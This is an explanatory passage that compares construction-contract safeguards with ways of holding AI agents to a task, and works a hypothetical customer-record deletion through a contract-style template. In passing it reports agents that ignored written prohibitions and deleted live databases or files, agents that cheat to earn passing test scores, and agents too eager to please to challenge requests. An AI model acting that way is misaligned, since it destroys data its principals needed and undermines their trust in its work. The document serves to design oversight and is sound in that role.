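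Commissioning also takes effort, because somebody independent has to compare the finished work with the requirement and use judgment where the wording is loose, as with "easy for elderly residents to use". That is too much effort for the color of a heading but reasonable for a page that hundreds of people will rely on. The comparison should continue after the page goes live, just as some commissioning tests wait until July. If two groups arrive for the same room in October, the programmer should correct the tests as well as the page.

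## What holds a contractor, or an AI agent, to its task

An inspection may show that the library's roof leaks, but somebody still has to make the roofer repair it. Building contracts do this mainly with money. The owner holds back some of the payment, other companies guarantee some of the money, and the contractor risks losing the rest of the job.

### Payment as the work proceeds

Suppose the library costs $6 million and the town pays in monthly installments. Before the first payment, the contractor divides the price among the parts of the work, assigning $400,000 to the foundations, for example. Each month it applies for payment for the work it has finished. Under the AIA's A201, the architect has seven days to certify the amount or give reasons for withholding it. Valid reasons include defective work, unpaid subcontractors, and evidence that the unpaid balance won't cover the remaining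 work.

This arrangement works only if the contractor divides the price honestly. A contractor that assigns $700,000 to those foundations collects $300,000 early and has less reason to finish the building. The architect can therefore ask for supporting data and object to the figures.

A201 protects the contractor too. Before starting work, the contractor can ask for evidence that the town has arranged funding. If a payment is seven days late, the contractor can give seven more days' notice and then stop work.

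Retainage is a share of each payment that the owner keeps until the work is nearly complete. At 5%, the town would eventually hold $300,000, so a contractor with $20,000 of repairs left would lose far more by leaving than by finishing. Under A201, the owner releases retainage at substantial completion, less an amount for unfinished items, so retainage does little to secure repairs during the following year. Under English contracts, the owner commonly keeps half of it for about another year.

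Retainage also harms firms that have done nothing wrong. The foundation subcontractor may finish in the second month and wait more than a year for its last 5%, or lose the money if the contractor goes bankrupt. California Legislature's *CA SB61* caps retainage at 5% on private contracts signed from January 1, 2026, including payments to subcontractors. A bill before the UK Parliament (2026) would ban it in construction. By September 30 the bill had completed its report stage in the House of Lords, with a third reading scheduled for October 20 (Salvador (2026), in *UK late-payment bill would cap terms and strengthen suppliers' rights*). According to RICS, the surveyors' professional body, the government also considered requiring project bank accounts.

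Osborne Clarke's *The Built Environment* reports that some members of the House of Lords asked how contractors would remain liable for defects after leaving the site. Owners could ask for a bank's letter of credit or a bond instead, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Retentions Ban Leaves Construction Facing A Risk Gap* warn that these may not protect them as well. In *New California law caps retention for private construction projects*, King & Spalding expects that some owners there will need extra security too. A cap seems the better compromise. In the library example, 5% is still 15 times the cost of the remaining repairs, while a ban would leave the town with only a claim to pursue.

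### Bonds, termination and damages for delay

A201 lets the town terminate the contract for serious failures, such as repeatedly supplying too few skilled workers. The architect must certify sufficient cause, and the town must give seven days' notice. If the town still owes $2 million at that point and another firm charges $2.6 million to finish, the first contractor owes the town the $600,000 difference.

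A contractor in that much trouble may be unable to pay. Under a performance bond, another company, called a surety, promises to have the work completed or pay the owner's loss up to a set limit. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the surety expects the contractor to repay it, so it examines the firm's finances and record before issuing a bond. This keeps some weak firms from bidding. Chakravarty and MacLeod add that a bond makes it harder for the lowest bidder to demand a higher price after winning.

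The town can also terminate without cause if it pays for the finished work, the costs of stopping, and any agreed fee.

Liquidated damages are a sum the parties fix in advance, usually for each day of delay. At $1,500 a day, a 30-day delay costs the contractor $45,000, so the contractor can justify spending up to $1,500 on overtime to save a day. Under A201, both parties give up claims for indirect losses such as rent and loss of use. If the library opens late and the town has to rent a temporary reading room, the town probably can't recover the rent unless the agreement provides for liquidated damages.

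American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages for delay that are meant to punish the contractor rather than estimate the owner's loss. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, English courts have allowed larger sums, as long as they aren't out of all proportion to the owner's legitimate interest in timely completion.

### Warranties, insurance, licenses and reputation

The contractor warrants that its materials are new and of good quality, and that the work conforms to the contract and is free from defects. If a lock fails, the town therefore doesn't have to prove that the contractor was careless, though the warranty excludes damage from abuse or poor maintenance.

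Insurance mainly ensures that injured people and owners of damaged property get paid, and it can weaken the incentive to be careful. Under A201, the town and the contractor waive claims against each other for fire damage that the property insurance covers, so a contractor whose welder burns down half the library may owe the town nothing for the insured loss. Insurers restore some of the incentive by charging contractors with bad safety records more for workers' injury coverage. Liability policies also generally don't cover the cost of redoing a contractor's own poor work.

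A201 requires the contractor to be licensed where the law requires a license. In California, an unlicensed contractor can't sue for payment and may have to return what it has already received. Reputation matters most to contractors that depend on invitations from private owners. Public owners often have to accept the lowest bid from a firm capable of the work, so an unpleasant but competent contractor may keep winning contracts.

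### Employees and independent contractors

Suppose a roofer drops a roll of membrane onto a parked car. If the roofer works for the town's maintenance department, the town usually has to pay, because employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. If the roofer works for an independent roofing company, the company usually pays instead.

To tell an employee from an independent contractor, American courts mainly ask whether the hiring party has the right to control how the person works, as well as the result. They also consider who supplies the tools and whether the worker runs a separate business. The wording of the contract doesn't decide the question. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that a group of FedEx drivers in California were employees, even though their contracts called them independent contractors, because FedEx could control such things as their appearance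 and vehicles.

Leaving means and methods to the contractor therefore helps protect the town from liability. There are exceptions, such as when the work is unusually dangerous or the town chose the contractor carelessly. The town may also be liable if it keeps control over part of the work and uses it badly. For example, if its representative orders the roofers to hoist the membrane over the parking lot and it falls on a car, the town may have to pay for the damage.

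### What takes the place of these supports for an AI agent

The agent that builds the library's reservations page has no bank account or license to lose. The closest equivalents to those penalties mostly affect the people and companies behind it.

| Support in construction | Nearest counterpart for an agent | Who has a reason to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Progress payments and retainage | Subscription or usage fees, usually owed even if the work is poor | The seller, if customers might leave |
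| Performance bond | A deposit that is forfeit if the work fails, so far mainly a proposal | Whoever supplies the deposit |
| Liquidated damages | Service credits, typically for outages and not for mistakes | The seller |
| Warranty | Very little, since sellers usually disclaim the accuracy of an agent's output | Hardly anyone |
| Insurance | Coverage for AI errors, which some insurers sell and others exclude | The businesses that sell or use the agent |
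| License | Voluntary tests and certificates | The developer |
| Termination | Stopping the agent and canceling its access | The seller |
| Reputation | Published test results and users' experience | The developer |

A contractor that expects the architect to withhold $30,000 may work more carefully. Withholding a fee from an AI agent's seller doesn't change how the agent behaves during the task. Training shapes the agent's behavior, but it happens before the task, and the programmer usually has no part in it.

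Tomašev and colleagues propose a closer imitation of a bond. Before work starts, the agent's deposit and the customer's payment would go into escrow. The work would count as successful unless the customer challenged it within a set period and put up a matching deposit. If software couldn't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who got the money. The matching deposit would discourage frivolous complaints, but it could also discourage a customer who can't spare the money. A person or company would have to supply the agent's deposit, so the threat of losing it would mainly influence them.

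Reputation is also harder to attach to an agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator could earn a good reputation with one model and then secretly substitute another. It proposes tying an agent's identity to a digital fingerprint of its model and checking whether the agent's behavior still matches.

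Tomašev and colleagues would give more freedom to agents that have performed well. That is reasonable only for work similar to what the agent has already done, because a hundred well-written pages are poor evidence that an agent will delete records safely.

Permissions have to provide much of the control over an AI agent that money provides over a contractor. Under the same proposal, an agent that delegates a task passes on only the access the task requires. The sub-agent that designs the reservations page could read the list of rooms but not residents' card numbers. Access to sensitive systems would expire when the task ended, or immediately if the sub-agent behaved suspiciously.

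Logs restrain an agent only if somebody reads them, but they can show who authorized an action. They should be stored where the agent can't edit them.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

An AI agent is neither an employee nor an independent contractor, because both are legal persons. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If control were the only test, the agent would resemble an employee, because the programmer can read every command and stop the work at any time. But the agent's developer controls the training, which the programmer can't inspect.

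Courts and legislatures have so far resisted attempts to blame the software. In a 2024 case, Air Canada denied responsibility for its website chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, arguing in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that somebody else was at fault.

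A revised European Union directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can seek compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't help a library that lost its reservations. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other AI cases.

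These rules make some person or company answerable, but they often leave the developer and the business that uses the agent to divide the loss by contract. Sellers commonly use their standard terms to limit what they will pay.

Ramil and colleagues want to link every autonomous action to a responsible human, who would authorize the agent for a limited time and purpose. Otherwise, they argue, an owner could deny responsibility for what the agent did. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a human this way can create a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no meaningful control and is there only to absorb the blame. They also doubt that a user can reasonably audit a sub-agent several steps down a chain.

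The proposed alternative is a "liability firebreak". At certain points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Accepting liability would resemble a general contractor's responsibility for its subcontractors, but it would mean little unless the agent were backed by a company with the money to pay for damages.

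Legal scholars also disagree about whether the agent should have duties of its own. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs lack intentions, so the law should concentrate on the people and companies that design and use them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties on agents themselves, even without making them legal persons, and that agents should be designed to refuse to break the law. Otherwise someone could use an agent to break the law for them. The two approaches are partly compatible, since an agent's duty to refuse can prevent harm, but people or companies would still have to compensate anyone who was harmed.

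The rule about retained control is a sensible guide to dividing the loss. PocketOS, for example, controlled where it kept its access token, the hosting company controlled whether a deletion needed confirmation, and the model's developer controlled the training of an agent that ignored a written prohibition. If the last person who typed an instruction had to pay for the whole loss, the other two parties would have little reason to improve.

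### How the differences affect each procedure

Some construction procedures exist because a contractor may bid low and recover the difference through claims. An agent earns nothing from a change order, so it has no financial reason to keep quiet about an omission such as a missing door. Rules for pricing changes and giving notice of claims are much less important for agents. Limits on who can authorize a change are as necessary for agents as for contractors, because an agent can exceed its instructions even when it doesn't profit. A seller that charges by usage earns more when its agent works longer, so the programmer should also set a spending limit.

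An agent may have learned bad habits if its training reward differed from what its designer wanted, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. An agent trained to earn passing scores may cheat to get them, and some agents do so far more often than others. This makes independent inspection more important. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent trained to please may be reluctant to challenge a request. A contractor protects itself from liability by reporting an error in the drawings, but an agent gains no such protection. The duty to report defects is therefore less reliable with agents, so the programmer should ask what is wrong with a plan before approving it.

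When a contractor stops to ask a question, the idle crew can account for most of the cost. An agent can wait at very little cost, so nearly the whole cost of its question is the programmer's time, and there is a stronger case for asking before work starts. Mock-ups also become more useful, because the programmer can ask for three versions of the reservations page and compare them the same morning, whereas the town can't build three libraries and keep the best one.

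Those savings disappear when an action can't be undone. If a contractor starts to demolish the wrong wall, someone nearby may notice and stop the work, but the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Warranties and correction periods lose most of their value in such cases, while hold points and advance approval become more important. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that the system can automatically give a failed task to another agent if the task is reversible, but should stop the work or bring in a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

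Contractors also learn their trade's customs from people who correct them. A roofer who ignores local practice is likely to hear about it from the supplier and the building inspector. An agent may have nobody to tell it how things are done at this library. The rules for inferring ordinary details still work for the agent, but its inferences about local practice need more checking.

Finally, a contractor can decline a job or charge more for a risky one. If six roofers refuse to bid, the town has reason to suspect the design. An agent will attempt almost any harmless task at the usual price, so the programmer gets no such warning. Under the English rule, a contractor accepts the risks of the design it agrees to build. That rule depends on the contractor's freedom to refuse, which is another reason to apply *Spearin* to agents instead.

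## An agent's task written in the form of a building contract

Suppose a company that sells and repairs washing machines has 2.4 million customer records, and its data manager tells an AI agent to "delete the customer records we no longer need". The company and its figures are invented. The instruction makes the action fairly clear but leaves the target vague, which was the most harmful kind of omission in UnderSpecBench.

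### Three readings of the instruction

| What "no longer need" could mean | What the agent would delete | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| The records are old | 328,000 records with no activity for seven years | Some are evidence in lawsuits, and a court could penalize the company for destroying them |
| The customers are inactive | 1.1 million people who have bought nothing for two years | The company can't warn them about a dangerous machine or check their ten-year guarantees |
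| The records are duplicates | 90,000 records that share a name and address with another | A father and son with the same name become one customer, and one of them loses his guarantee |

"Delete" is unclear too. It could mean hiding the records from staff, removing them from the live database, or erasing them from every backup as well.

A careful agent would ask. In an example from the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user tells the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. In the data manager's task, archiving would defeat the purpose, because the company wants to stop holding the data. The data manager knows this but the agent doesn't, so the data manager should include it in the instruction.

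### The task, part by part

The data manager means the old records, except those under legal hold. The company's lawyers have ordered everyone to preserve those because they may be evidence. Written like a building contract, the task might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Result | No company database contains a customer record whose last purchase, payment or repair was before December 1, 2019. The only exceptions are records under legal hold and the 30-day copy described below. |
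| Fixed requirements | Leave records under legal hold unchanged. Delete only from the live customer table. Before the first deletion, the data manager's script will copy every record on the approved list and restore 1,000 of them as a trial. Wait until the trial succeeds. The script will erase the copy after 30 days. Stop on December 18 even if the work is unfinished. |
| Methods | Choose your own queries, batch sizes and order of work. |
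| Sources | For anything not stated here, consult the retention policy, then the records of last year's deletion, then ordinary practice. The earlier source prevails. For legal holds, check both the lawyers' register and the flag on each record. Neither prevails over the other. |
| Questions | Look for the answer in the sources first. Ask if a wrong assumption would probably cost more than the time it takes to answer. Always ask if the register and a flag disagree. Send the questions together, with proposed answers, before preparing the list. |
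| Submittal | Send a dry-run list of the records to delete, with counts by year. Put any departures from this task at the top. Delete nothing until the data manager approves the list. |
| Surprises | Log a harmless one, such as an empty table, and continue. If you have to change your method but not what you delete, tell the data manager and continue. If it involves a legal hold, another system or a record that isn't on the list, stop that part, ask, and continue with the rest. |
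| Tests | After the first 1,000 deletions and again at the end, check that the deleted records were all on the list and that every record under hold is still there. At the end, check that no record on the list remains. The data manager will also run a test that you can't see. |

"Older than seven years" needs a starting point. Someone who opened an account in 2009 and had a machine repaired last month has an old account but a recent record. The result also needs an exception for the 30-day copy, because otherwise the agent couldn't meet both requirements.

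The trial restoration is there because a backup may not work when somebody needs it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's latest Model Spec addresses this kind of mistake by requiring the company's models to treat side effects as real unless somebody explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation.

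The agent should use a database account that can read everything but delete only from the live customer table. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's entire upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

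The copy also reduces the number of questions worth asking. While it exists, the data manager can reverse most wrong deletions in an hour, so when the agent has a small doubt, the expected loss from going ahead is usually less than the loss from stopping to ask. Legal holds are different, because the company might have to explain even a temporary deletion to a court.

The data manager approves a saved list of record numbers, not the query that produced it, because the same query could select different records three days later. If a customer on the list buys a machine in the meantime, the agent should keep that record. The agent may delete fewer records than the data manager approved, but none that are not on the list.

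### Running the task

The agent finds 328,000 records with no activity since the cutoff. The register and the flags both show the same 18,000 of them under hold, which leaves 310,000 candidates.

The two sources conflict on 4,200 of the candidate records. For 2,900, the flag is on but the register shows that the lawyers have released the hold. For the other 1,300, the register lists a hold but the flag is off. The agent notices that the records belong to only seven lawsuits, so it sends one message with seven entries instead of 4,200 questions. It proposes following the register.

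A lawyer spends 40 minutes checking and finds that the register is right about six of the lawsuits, but the seventh has reopened and nobody has updated the register. That lawsuit involves 200 of the 2,900 records. If the task had ranked the register above the flags, the agent would have deleted those 200 without asking. The lawyer keeps them, along with the 1,300.

The question would have been worth asking even if the agent had been 90% sure of the register. If deleting evidence would create 2,000 minutes of work for the lawyers, the expected loss from not asking is 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 minutes, five times as long as the lawyer spent answering.

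The agent's dry-run list contains 308,500 records. The data manager reads the counts by year and sees 12,000 customers whose last activity is dated 1970, although the company opened in 1998. Many computer systems count time from January 1, 1970, so a missing date can appear as that day. These customers came from a firm the company bought, and nobody had imported their activity dates. The data manager takes them off the list until somebody finds the dates.

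The data manager also runs the hidden test on the list. Before the work began, she had chosen 40 real customers, half of whom should stay, and written a script to check the list for them. The script finds one customer who should stay. He bought a machine in 2015 and had a free repair in 2024. The agent missed the repair because the workshop keeps its repairs in a separate table, and the agent had relied on an activity date that changes only when a customer buys or pays for something.

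The agent's own tests would have passed, because they compare deletions with the list, and the list was wrong. The data manager tells the agent that it has missed some repairs but doesn't identify the customer, so she can use the same test again. The agent finds 1,900 customers whose repairs it missed and submits a shorter list with the changes marked.

| | Records |
|---|---|
| No activity since the cutoff, according to the stored dates | 328,000 |
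| Under hold according to both sources | −18,000 |
| Candidates | 310,000 |
| Conflicting entries that the lawyer keeps | −1,500 |
| Missing dates | −12,000 |
| Recent repairs | −1,900 |
| Approved for deletion | 294,600 |

The script makes the copy, the trial restoration works, and the agent deletes the first 1,000 records, then pauses to run its tests. The task has to include this pause because nobody could step in quickly enough once the deletion is under way. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an incident in which Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files a second. At that rate, the agent would delete everything on the list in less than 11 minutes.

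After 140,000 deletions, the agent finds a forgotten backup from 2022 on the same server. It contains 1.7 million customer records, including most of those on the list. The required result covers every company database, including this backup, but the agent may delete only from the live table. It reports the backup, leaves it alone and continues with the approved list.

Without the rule on surprises, the agent might have deleted the whole backup to achieve the result, including any records under hold. Or it might have reported success while the company still had copies of most of the deleted records. The data manager makes the backup a separate task with its own dry run. The agent finishes the list, which leaves 2,105,400 records in the live table, not counting new customers.

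### What the procedures cost, and what they miss

| Human work | Problem it caught | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the task | The wrong meaning of "no longer need" | 60 |
| Setting up the copy and the limited account | None this time | 30 |
| Answering the question about holds | 4,200 conflicting entries | 40 |
| Reviewing the list, twice | 12,000 missing dates | 25 |
| Preparing and running the hidden test | 1,900 recent repairs | 50 |
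| Deciding about the backup | The forgotten backup | 15 |
| Reading the final test results | None this time | 10 |
| Total | | 230 |

The total is just under four hours. Much of the preparation is reusable, so the same job might take two hours next year.

Approving the deletions in batches would take less time but accomplish much less. With 1,000 records in each batch, the data manager would see 295 prompts, which would take about 98 minutes at 20 seconds each. A prompt that showed only record numbers would reveal none of these problems, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the last prompt.

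The example was written to include a problem for most of the procedures to catch, so it can't show how often each one would help in practice. It also includes a problem that none of them catches. A week before the deletion, one of the company's lawyers received a letter about fires in a 2016 model. He hasn't entered it in the register yet, and 36 of the customers it concerns are on the list.

No source mentions a hold on these 36 records, so the agent has no reason to ask about one. They look like any other old records in the dry run, and the data manager couldn't have included them in the hidden test because she didn't know about the letter. The lawyer enters the dispute 41 days after the deletion and 11 days after the script erased the copy. Similarly, none of the drawings showed the dam that flooded Spearin's dry dock.

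Keeping the copy for 90 days would have saved the records, but the company would have held the data of 294,600 people for two more months. An easier precaution is to ask every lawyer whether any dispute is missing from the register. This would probably be worth the few minutes it takes, though it works only if the right lawyer remembers the letter.

### Which parts current agent tools provide

The data manager could put the lasting parts of this task, such as the rules on holds and copies, in a standing instruction file. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md*, the most widely shared format is Markdown text with no required fields. If a project has several such files, the nearest one takes precedence. OpenAI's main code repository had 88 of these files when the page was written.

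The contents of these files vary. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, recommends including the commands to run, the files that need special handling, and what must be true before a change is complete. The last two correspond to fixed requirements and acceptance tests. By contrast, the example in GitLab's *Custom rules* has only three rules, all about style, such as using single quotation marks. The Agentic AI Foundation itself cautions that wide adoption of the format isn't evidence that it changes what agents do.

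An instruction file can't stop a deletion. Anthropic explains that such files influence what Claude tries to do, while separate permission rules determine what Claude Code allows. An "ask" rule, which requires approval before a command runs, matches the command as written, so a rule about a deletion command could miss the same deletion inside a script. The limited database account is therefore the safer control.

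Claude Code's plan mode can serve as the submittal step. In this mode, the agent can explore but normally can't edit files until the user approves a plan. The user can edit the plan before approving it, then either review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode. A plan describes steps, so the data manager still has to ask for the list of records and the counts.

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. By default, it blocks several actions relevant to this task, including changing the structure of live databases, mass deletion in cloud storage, and removing a data store that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Anthropic says it also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. That is a good reason to list the mandatory questions in the task.

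Auto mode treats approval narrowly, much as the task does. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a shared history of code) doesn't lift the block, because the user has to name the particular history. Each approval normally covers one action. An instruction such as "wait until I review" also blocks the action until the user lifts the restriction, but the restriction can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a guarantee.

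OpenAI's Codex comes closest to the task's grades of authority. According to *Agent approvals & security*, an automatic reviewer can let low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed, requires sufficient authorization from the user for high-risk ones, and blocks critical ones. Codex's grades depend on risk, whereas the task's grades also depend on whether the data manager has to know. Codex can also log approval decisions if the user turns logging on.

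The reviewer sees only actions that already need approval. By default, Codex can change files in its working folder but has no network access, so it would have to ask before reaching a database on the company's server. If the customer records were in a file in the working folder, Codex could delete them without review.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec contains the closest published counterpart to the whole template, a "scope of autonomy" that sets which subsidiary goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The scope should be a structured record with fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost, and it must include a time after which the model stops. The December 18 deadline in the deletion task follows that rule. Any sub-agents must work within the same scope.

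Some of this has reached consumer products. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots as continuously running agents whose users give them goals and define what they may do alone. Dots also have custom rules and a separate check before they act.

| Part of the task | What these tools supply | What the data manager has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Result, fixed requirements and sources | A place to write them | The content, and a ranking of the sources |
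| Questions | A way for the agent to ask | The list of mandatory questions |
| Submittal | Approval of a plan | A dry-run list, with approval limited to it |
| Surprises | Rules that allow, ask or deny | The middle grade, which is to tell her and continue |
| Restorable copy | Little for a company database | The copy, its storage and the trial restoration |
| Hidden test | Nothing ready-made | A script that the agent can't read |

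### A short version for a small task

Suppose the data manager now wants to correct a misspelling on the company's website, which keeps every earlier version of each page. The whole task could be: "On the customer form, change 'Adress' to 'Address'. If you find the same mistake elsewhere, tell me but don't change it."

This version keeps the result, an exact target and one rule about surprises. The data manager can drop the ranking of sources, the mandatory questions, the dry run and the hidden test because the website's software already keeps a copy and she can check the finished work by looking at the form. Ji and colleagues call naming the exact target the easiest precaution for a user, and here it takes only a few words.

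Using the full template for such a task could even do harm, by adding to approval fatigue.

The data manager should still check that the change is trivial. If the delivery company's software looks for the word "Adress" in a file that the form produces every night, correcting the spelling could stop the next day's deliveries. She could restore the old spelling in a minute, but the customers would already have waited at home for their machines. So the agent should find out what uses the word before it changes anything.
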